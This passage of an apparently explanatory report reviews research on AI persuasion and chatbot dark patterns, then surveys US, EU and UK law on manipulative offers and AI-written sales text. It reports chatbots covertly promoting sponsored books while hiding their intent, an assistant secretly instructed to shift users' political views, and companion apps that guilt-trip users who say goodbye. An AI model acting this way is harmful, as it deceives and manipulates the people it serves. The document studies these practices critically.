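One reason is that the researchers measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked how persuasive an advertisement seemed and how much people would pay, while the other two teams measured opinions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, points out that some experiments on personalisation did not measure whether beliefs or behaviour changed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, reports that people rated real Facebook advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality, but people can admire an advertisement written in their style without wanting the product.

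The studies also differed in their data and subject matter. A text promoting a weekend in Rome can describe nightlife to one person and ruins to another, whereas an argument for sanctions on China may have one version that is strongest for nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, writing for a typical member of a group instead of the actual reader.

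The debates let GPT-4 respond to the other person. Its instructions also limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than in a 200-word message with room for several. But chance is also a possible explanation, because the $117 result and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data both only narrowly reached statistical significance.

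In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't rule out effective AI personalisation, and they think future models or other methods might do better. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a recent review, considers the later evidence stronger. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a large later study that tried three ways of personalising arguments and found only a comparatively small effect. Most likely, a profile sometimes helps a little, and helps most when the product actually offers different things to different people.

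### AI against professional fundraisers

AI can be very persuasive in conversation without a detailed profile of the other person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including champion debaters. For their last experiment, they recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

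Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

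Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to use the same strategy with everyone, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. Their earlier experiments on political opinions help explain why this might work. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

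Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling when their partner had made things up. A seller could therefore gain from a chatbot that gives customers many unchecked claims.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These experiments paid people to have a conversation about a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, so the new one had that information from the start.

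After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The hidden campaign moved support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the campaign may have had no effect on that measure. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

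The assistant found an opening to raise the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted users never saw it mentioned. When the policy came up, the relevant sentences typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time their effect was measured.

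Hidden persuasion also had a drawback for the provider, because targeted users were slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it. They were also slightly more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Studies of political persuasion are a poor guide to how often a shopping chatbot has a chance to persuade. Few people ask an assistant about basic income, but everyone who asks a shopping chatbot for headphones is asking for a recommendation. The size of the effect may also differ for purchases. Changing a survey answer involves no money, and the charity donors gave away a bonus they had only just received. A buyer has a budget, can compare prices and may return a disappointing product.

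*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to real shopping. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
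|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to sell. It then praised the sponsored books and either added warnings to its descriptions of the others or described them flatly. The warnings and flat descriptions had the strongest associations with choosing a sponsored book. Fitting the description to the reader had a weaker but still significant association. Because the researchers didn't vary these techniques separately, the associations don't prove what caused the choices. The chatbot rarely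 made things up, so someone checking its statements one by one would miss most of the steering.

The labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The labelled version also ran a few weeks later with different participants. The labels clearly left most of the effect in place, but the evidence doesn't show that they are useless.

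Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the sponsored books, but most participants may not have much wanted any of the books. The chatbot changed which book people chose without making them more willing to give up money for it. That would be much more valuable to a sponsor than to a shop that earns the same from every book.

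Participants in this experiment did not spend their own money, and the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser could promote books that suited the reader, which might increase sales and mislead readers less. Results could also differ for expensive products, since people usually check more carefully before spending $900 than before choosing a free book.

### When a user tries to say goodbye

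Chatbots can also word their messages to keep people from leaving. Companion apps offer artificial friends or partners, and many earn money from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI model pose as a user of six such apps. The model went through a short chat and a goodbye 200 times on each app.

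In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used an emotional appeal to delay the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common appeal was that the user was leaving too soon, followed by the suggestion that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes wellbeing and produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals copied from the audit.

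| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

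According to the paper's summary, such replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was very small. The largest gain in time was under a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led some people to reply to the more forceful messages. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

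Everyone in a group received the same sentence, so the effect didn't depend on personal data. It came from an emotional appeal made as people were leaving. Amazon similarly placed its offers between "End Membership" and the final button. Emotional appeals may also backfire, since in a further experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others.

### Other dark patterns in chatbots

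*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), published in May 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, gives a broader classification. It considers which dark patterns already described for websites, games and other technologies could apply to chatbots, and lists 37 in five groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Sharing users' data by default |
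| Misleading information | A chatbot claims to be a therapist |
| Prolonging use | ChatGPT ends an answer with a teaser about what it could reveal next |
| False emotional connection | A companion claims to have watched a film and liked it |
| Pressure to pay | Replika sends blurred "romantic selfies" that the user can't open |

The classification is useful as a checklist but doesn't measure how common the patterns are, and some are only hypothetical. For example, a company could threaten to delete an AI companion's memories unless the user pays, but Joshi and colleagues say this has not yet been observed. Their entry on "hyper-personalization" describes persuasion profiling, in which a chatbot reuses techniques that worked on the same user before. They present this as a risk without giving an example. They also found no evidence of companies deliberately timing advertisements for when users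 are emotionally vulnerable.

Disguised advertising is a more immediate concern. OpenAI has announced advertisements in the free versions of ChatGPT, and Joshi and colleagues note that users often can't tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because of their own data, search results or a commercial deal. They propose clear labels on paid recommendations. These would at least tell users about the deal, though the bookshop experiment suggests that many would follow the advice anyway.

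In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants eleven situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, to see whether people notice such patterns. Participants readily noticed commercial bias, intrusive questions and exaggerated agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient.

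Participants in this study spotted commercial bias easily, but only 22% of people using the openly promotional chatbot in the bookshop reported any. This may be because real users see only one reply, with no neutral one to compare it with. An inspector can recreate the comparison by asking the same chatbot for the drawbacks of the product it recommends and the advantages of two rivals, then checking the answers against independent reviews.

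### Data, arguments or conversation

Of the possible reasons a message persuades more, personal data has the weakest evidence. It added nothing on average to GPT-4's political messages, and its gains in the debates and the Rome advertisements were uncertain. The evidence that better arguments persuade more is stronger, because the AI lost its advantage over expert debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But that restriction changed the speed, length and content of the messages together, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims alone made the difference.

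Conversation by itself seems to add little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones clearly persuaded people more than a generic AI message. In the bookshop, a chatbot that described every book neutrally sold hardly more sponsored books than a search page. Conversation matters more for giving a model time to present arguments and letting customers say what they care about. A chatbot can therefore personalise its pitch without a stored profile, so legal limits on profiling may restrain it less than they would a targeted email.

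A shop could separate these effects by randomly giving visitors a fixed text or a chatbot, each either tailored to their profile or not. Suppose 3.0% buy after reading the untailored text, 3.1% after reading the tailored text, 3.6% after using the untailored chatbot and 3.8% after using the tailored one. The chatbot alone would account for 0.6 points of the 0.8-point gain, tailoring alone for 0.1, and the combination for the remaining 0.1. For a fair comparison, the fixed text would have to contain the same facts as the chatbot's answers.

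## How United States law treats manipulative offers and AI-written text

No general US federal law bans dark patterns by name. A lawyer judging an offer would usually start with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. If the offer is an online subscription, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) adds specific duties. The lawyer would then check state and city rules, some of which are stricter than federal law.

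### Deception and unfairness

The standard account of deception is a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. It has three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a practice misled anyone. It considers the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. A countdown clock that resets when the page reloads meets all three elements of deception, because a reasonable shopper would believe the deadline and might hurry to meet it. A sales pitch disguised as a survey can also be deceptive. The FTC has found deception where a salesperson misrepresented the purpose of the first contact, and a seller may break the law even if the buyer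 learns the truth before paying.

Sellers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The policy statement gives the example of someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also doesn't usually pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously.

A practice that creates no false impression can still be unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) notes that several courts have held that billing people without their express informed consent is unfair. A pre-ticked $6 protection plan is a harder case, because the seller can argue that a buyer who read the page would have unticked the box. The confirmshaming on Delish's free newsletter would probably be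 lawful under both the deception and unfairness tests.

### What online subscriptions must do

ROSCA applies to negative options sold online. Under the United States Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021), nobody may charge a consumer through such an offer without doing three things:

- clearly and conspicuously disclosing all material terms before obtaining billing information
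- obtaining the consumer's express informed consent before charging
- providing simple ways to stop recurring charges

The FTC had already interpreted Section 5 as imposing similar duties, but ROSCA makes it easier to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a provision the FTC had long used to obtain refunds allowed only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds for ROSCA violations, as well as civil penalties.

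ROSCA doesn't define "simple", and it doesn't cover subscriptions sold by post or in person. According to the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, Uber argued in court that ROSCA covers third-party billers and not companies that bill their own customers. That argument is hard to reconcile with the section on negative options, which applies to "any person" who charges a consumer.

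Regulators often use both laws in one case. The FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact-lens retailer on 2 October 2026, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. They alleged that its advertised prices left out large mandatory fees and that it didn't adequately disclose how to cancel automatic refills.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC has had a Negative Option Rule since 1973, but it covers only plans in which a seller announces a product and then sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs did. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that the rule covered 25 sellers.

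In October 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to extend the rule to all negative options in all media. The new version banned misrepresentations and required clear terms, informed consent and a way to cancel that was at least as easy as joining. Trade groups for cable companies, security firms and online advertisers challenged it within days, according to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026).

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. It did so because the FTC hadn't published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which is required when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The FTC had expected a smaller effect, but an administrative law judge at the agency later found it would exceed that threshold. The court didn't decide whether the FTC had the power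 to adopt such a rule, and the 1973 version came back into force.

On 11 March 2026 the FTC started again with an advance notice, in which it asks for evidence before proposing any text. Comments were due on 13 April. According to the notice, complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, though some of that increase may reflect more subscriptions. The FTC also asks whether it is unfair to present a discount instead of promptly cancelling, and how much longer cancelling takes for people who decline the discount. Answers to the second question would help distinguish useful retention offers from obstacles to cancelling.

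The FTC could now propose a new rule, make narrower amendments or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). As of July 2026, the agency had given no timeline for a final rule (DLA Piper, 2026), and it appears not to have published any proposed text by early December. The previous attempt took about five years from advance notice to final rule.

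### Where California and New York go further

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines a dark pattern as a user interface that has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing people's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent under the Act, so a company that needs permission to use someone's data can't rely on a click it got with a confusing screen. Under California's privacy regulations, the designer's intent is relevant but not decisive. The definition governs privacy choices and doesn't make every manipulative sales page unlawful.

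New York State requires cancelling a subscription to be as easy as agreeing to it. New York City adopted its own rule in July 2026, effective from 1 October. Inside Privacy's *New York City Adopts Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) identifies the main differences between the state and city rules.

| Subject | New York State | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling after joining in person | Online or by telephone | Online |
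| Civil penalties | Up to $100 for one violation, or $500 if the seller knew; higher limits for several violations from one act | $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one |
| Genuine mistakes | A defence if the seller had reasonable procedures to prevent them | No express defence |
| Refunds | At the court's discretion | Everything charged after the customer first tried to cancel |

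The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) also requires reminders. If a plan's first paid term was a year or longer and it renews for at least six months, sellers must notify customers 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline. For a free trial of more than a month, the reminder must arrive 3 to 21 days before the deadline, so a typical 30-day trial needs no reminder. The rule allows retention offers as long as they don't obstruct or unreasonably delay cancellation. It exempts banks, insurers and some other regulated businesses.

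### When software writes and chooses the words

Suppose a language-learning app costs "$5 for the first month, then $30 a month". The company's software shortens this to "Only $5". A bandit algorithm finds that the short headline sells best and shows it to nearly everyone. No one at the company has approved it.

The headline probably meets the test for deception. It suggests a total price of $5, a reasonable buyer could believe it, and the FTC presumes that claims about cost are material. The test doesn't depend on who or what wrote the words. The company would have a better defence if "then $30 a month" appeared just below in equally large type.

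Under the unfairness test, the main question is whether buyers could reasonably have avoided the $30 charge. The company may comply with ROSCA despite its deceptive headline if the full terms appear clearly before the card form and buyers expressly agree to them. If the terms are in grey print below the button, the company probably breaks both laws.

An offer can be deceptive even if the seller didn't intend it to be, but evidence of intent can make a case easier to prove, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. When software generated the wording, the seller may have had no such intention, so the FTC would have to rely on the text itself or on a survey of buyers. That shouldn't be difficult for a claim about price, but it could be for a vaguer claim.

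Knowledge matters more for penalties, because to collect civil penalties for a ROSCA violation, the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances imply it knew. A company could argue that nobody had read the headline, but this becomes less convincing once customers complain about the $30 charge, or if the company set up the software to publish without review.

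The seller is the obvious defendant because it published the offer and took the money. Managers can also be personally liable if they took part in the practice or had authority to control it, but courts generally require some knowledge or reckless indifference before ordering them to pay. The September 2025 ruling against Amazon covered individual liability as well as the company's ROSCA violations.

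The liability of the software's maker is less certain. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to deceive. The tool could turn a few words of input into detailed product reviews containing invented facts. Rytr accepted an order to stop selling review-writing services, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, concluding that the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal helps companies that make general writing tools, but it doesn't excuse a seller who publishes the invented reviews.

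When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the message from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. A claim about a cure aimed at terminally ill people, for example, has to be clear to them. Software that personalises wording could create such a group without anyone naming it, by learning to send "Only $5" to people who tend to overlook renewal terms. The company would then find it hard to dismiss them as a few careless readers among the general public, because its software had selected them.

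ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) describes a proposed FTC policy under which companies could face charges for secretly varying prices according to what they think each customer will pay. The ordinary tests would still apply to a company that charges everyone $30 but varies its sales pitch.

### Test logs as evidence

A system that writes and tests its own text usually records every version, when it ran, how many people saw it and how many bought. These logs could help prove several parts of a case.

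Suppose the app's software showed each headline to 100,000 people. The headline with the full price produced 2,000 sales, and "Only $5" produced 3,000. The difference is strong evidence that the wording was material, because it changed what people bought. It also helps estimate the harm. If the 1,000 extra buyers each paid for one month they didn't want, they lost $30,000 in total.

Proving that the headline misled those buyers would take further evidence, such as refund requests, early cancellations or a survey. If the logs show that refunds doubled under "Only $5" and that a manager received a weekly report of the increase, they would also be evidence of knowledge.

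Logs can help the seller too. They might show that only 200 people saw a bad headline before an employee removed it, or that the seller had tested whether buyers understood the price. Without logs, the seller might be unable to show what a particular customer saw, because the text could have changed several times that day.

The vacated federal rule would have required some sellers to keep proof of consent for three years, but would have exempted most sellers that used a tick box or signature. The FTC has asked for comments on a similar requirement. For AI-written pages, proof that someone ticked a box is of limited use unless the record also identifies the wording beside the box.

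### What businesses object to

Companies say that new rules would force them to redesign websites, retrain staff and rewrite contracts. In its notice, the FTC asks for figures on these costs, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FTC Seeks Public Feedback on Negative Option Plans* (2026) highlights the FTC's question about reducing the burden on small businesses. But many sellers already bear some of the cost. Visa has required merchants since April 2020 to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a trial, as Rijo explains.

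Supporters of the New York rule point to its savings, which the Roosevelt Institute estimated at up to $162.5 million and at least 600,000 hours a year for adults in the city. The money is largely a transfer from sellers to customers, but the hours are a clear gain. In Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026), Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, acknowledges that automatic renewal has benefits too. None of the rules would ban it.

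Vagueness is a more serious complaint. A company can't know in advance when a cancellation process stops being "simple". Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* describes state renewal laws as a sometimes conflicting patchwork. During New York City's consultation, industry groups said they couldn't tell whether the draft banned retention offers, and the city reworded it to make clear that it didn't.

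The American Economic Liberties Project replies that clear rules fix vagueness, since the alternative is learning the limits one lawsuit at a time. This argument is persuasive for reminders and cancellation channels, which a rule can specify exactly. It is less persuasive for manipulative wording, because software could easily produce phrases that are not on a banned list. A general standard such as "likely to mislead" covers the new phrases too, but leaves some uncertainty.

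Critics also argue that the FTC tried to take too much power. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) objects that the 2024 rule would have extended civil penalties to false statements unrelated to the subscription terms. For example, a gym could have faced penalties for lying about its equipment. Supporters answer correctly that the court faulted only the FTC's procedure, but the next challenge could still raise the question of power. The FTC could avoid much of that dispute by limiting a new rule to terms, consent and cancellation, and Section 5 would still ban lies about the equipment.

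## How European Union and British law treats manipulative design and AI-written text

The European Union has both banned specific practices and applied a general standard since 2005, when it adopted the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). American regulators are still arguing over which approach to take. Britain was an EU member in 2005, and its current law still resembles the directive. Under both EU and British law, sellers are responsible for their sales text regardless of who or what wrote it, so AI-written copy mostly falls under rules that predate AI writing software.

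### The tests that apply to every seller

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere, as the European Commission explains in its proposal to replace the directive. An authority can find a practice unfair under any of four tests.

| Test | What the authority has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | The practice matches an entry on a list of practices that are always unfair | Falsely saying that an offer ends very soon, to rush people into deciding |
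| Misleading practice | A false statement, a deceptive presentation or a missing fact is likely to change the average consumer's decision | "Only €5" for a plan that costs €30 from the second month |
| Aggressive practice | Harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs free choice and is likely to change the decision | A seller that makes customers argue with three agents before they can cancel |
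| General clause | The seller falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' behaviour materially | A confusing design that fits none of the other tests |

The blacklist also covers a seller who falsely claims not to be acting for business purposes, which could apply to a sales pitch disguised as research.

The EU's Court of Justice describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, so sellers can argue that this consumer reads the small print. But in a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. An authority must still show that the particular practice was likely to materially distort those decisions.

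A 2015 ruling matters more for AI-written text. A Hungarian cable company, UPC, had given one customer the wrong dates for a bill. The court held that a false statement to a single person can be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. A company whose software writes a different message for each customer therefore can't excuse a false one by saying that only one person received it or that no employee intended it.

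Courts and authorities can also require a trader to prove its factual claims, so a shop that says "Only 2 left" may have to produce its stock records. Pre-ticked extras are easier to challenge than in the United States, because a separate directive on consumer rights lets a customer who did not untick a €6 protection plan get the money back.

### What the Digital Services Act leaves out

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This resembles the ban on dark patterns that the UCPD lacks, but it has two large gaps.

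Article 25 applies only to online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish material supplied by their users. A shop that sells only its own headphones isn't one, and small platforms are exempt. The article also doesn't apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, which excludes most manipulative offers and consent screens. It therefore mainly covers conduct such as steering people through a platform's own settings or making it hard to report illegal content.

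The Commission has nevertheless used it, fining the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X sold the blue tick that users had understood to mean a verified identity. The fine also covered failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The decision is a useful precedent for wording because it treated a misleading label as deception.

### Why the AI Act seldom reaches sales copy

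The AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically about AI, and Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative systems. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A breach requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
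- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Sales copy will usually not meet the last condition. Suppose an AI-written page falsely says that a sale ends tonight, and a shopper pays €60 for headphones that would have cost the same tomorrow. The first three conditions may be met, but the shopper has suffered little harm, having bought working headphones at the usual price. An unwanted €30 subscription is worse, though a month of it is still a small loss for most people. Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

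A regulator could argue that small losses count because the article also mentions harm to a group. If the same page cost 100,000 people €30 each, the group would have lost €3 million. It is uncertain whether many small losses add up to significant harm, and a regulator that can act more easily under the UCPD has little reason to test this. The ban more naturally fits cases where one person can lose a lot, as when a chatbot pushes someone already in debt towards another loan.

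The word "purposefully" may limit the ban less than it appears to. In guidelines issued in 2025, the Commission said that a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate. Its example was a model that learns manipulative techniques because its training rewards them. Training a model on clicks or sales carries this risk.

The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. It has no general requirement to label AI-written product descriptions or advertisements.

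### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act (COM(2026) 1100). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal and could change any part of it.

A regulation applies directly in every member state, but each country has to write a directive into its own law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the real reason for the switch is that the Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself, which it can do only under rules that apply directly.

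Article 10 contains the general ban, which would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would bind every trader with an online interface, including the headphone shop.

Besides the general ban, an annex lists ten digital practices that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that they include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal, writing after publication, names fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The pop-ups and the repeated attempts may be the same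 entry in the annex.

A blacklist is easier to enforce because the authority doesn't have to prove an effect on consumers. For a false low-stock claim, it would need to show only that the claim was false. Under the general ban in Article 10, it would have to argue that the claim was likely to deceive, manipulate or distort.

The Commission could add practices to the digital list, or modify entries, without a new law. This would address the problem that software can generate new wording faster than a parliament can ban it. It may also attract a legal challenge, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and the Council, and a company could argue that an outright ban is an essential element.

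The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. In coordinated cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with €1 billion in worldwide turnover, including €200 million in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €60 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €8 million.

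### Free trials

Christoph Busch, a law professor quoted in *Digitalregeln* ("Digital rules"; Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), says the trader would have to send a reminder when a free trial ends, and a paid contract would begin only if the customer expressly confirmed it. This would go further than the American rules, all of which allow automatic renewal.

Busch points out that the rule covers only completely free trials, so a seller could avoid it by charging €1. PDF Guru and Nebula, in the Genesis Tech case, both began with a small payment, and sellers like them would hardly need to change their offers. The European Commission's proposal would still require them to send reminders before renewals and allow online cancellation in a few clicks. Extending the confirmation rule to any introductory price far below the later one would close most of the loophole, though legislators would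 have to decide how far below.

### Profiling and personal prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or when the profile uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Other personalised advertising would stay legal. A Commission official called it a "lawful business model", according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* ("How the EU wants to protect consumers online").

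Article 13 would prohibit traders from using a customer's profile to set a price in a way reasonably likely to cause harm, if they know with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. For example, an airline could not raise a fare because a customer's profile showed that a recent bereavement had impaired their judgement, but it could still charge a customer more because they seemed rich.

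Neither article would oblige companies to collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker's law"), objects that a company that isn't certain who is vulnerable could keep charging vulnerable people personalised prices. That is true, but a shop that had to identify its depressed or indebted customers to protect them would need the kind of profile that critics don't want it to have. Meineck avoids this problem by proposing to ban all tracking and profiling for advertising, as well as price increases based on them.

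According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. The omission matters because a model can write messages that appeal to someone's money worries or loneliness without using data from the protected categories.

### Criticisms and replies

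Consumer groups welcomed the proposal. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a 2022 Commission study in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. A site could count towards that figure because of a single button that was slightly too bright, so the figure is better evidence that such designs are common than that nearly every site breaks the law.

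Lawyers had more reservations about the drafting. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the Act's title a misnomer because the regulation would cover unfair practices in shops and on doorsteps as well as online. They support the Commission's power to extend the blacklist but think that power should apply to the whole list. As drafted, the Commission could add a new website practice without further legislation, but not a new showroom practice.

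It is also unclear which law would apply where the Digital Fairness Act and the DSA overlap. Article 25 of the DSA gives way to the UCPD, and references to the UCPD would become references to the Digital Fairness Act. But the new act is meant to give way to the DSA where the two overlap. Read literally, each law could give way to the other when a marketplace manipulates its customers. A court would probably find a sensible answer, but it would be simpler to add a clarifying sentence to the final text.

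Article 17 mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. EDRi objects that this leaves users to turn the features off themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, says the Commission considered having them off by default and rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting business models. She expects the off switches to end up like cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. Those respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

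Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as daily streaks in exercise and language apps, and should be free to keep them. That is a good reason to offer a choice, but it doesn't favour either default, because people who enjoy streaks could switch them on as easily as others could switch them off.

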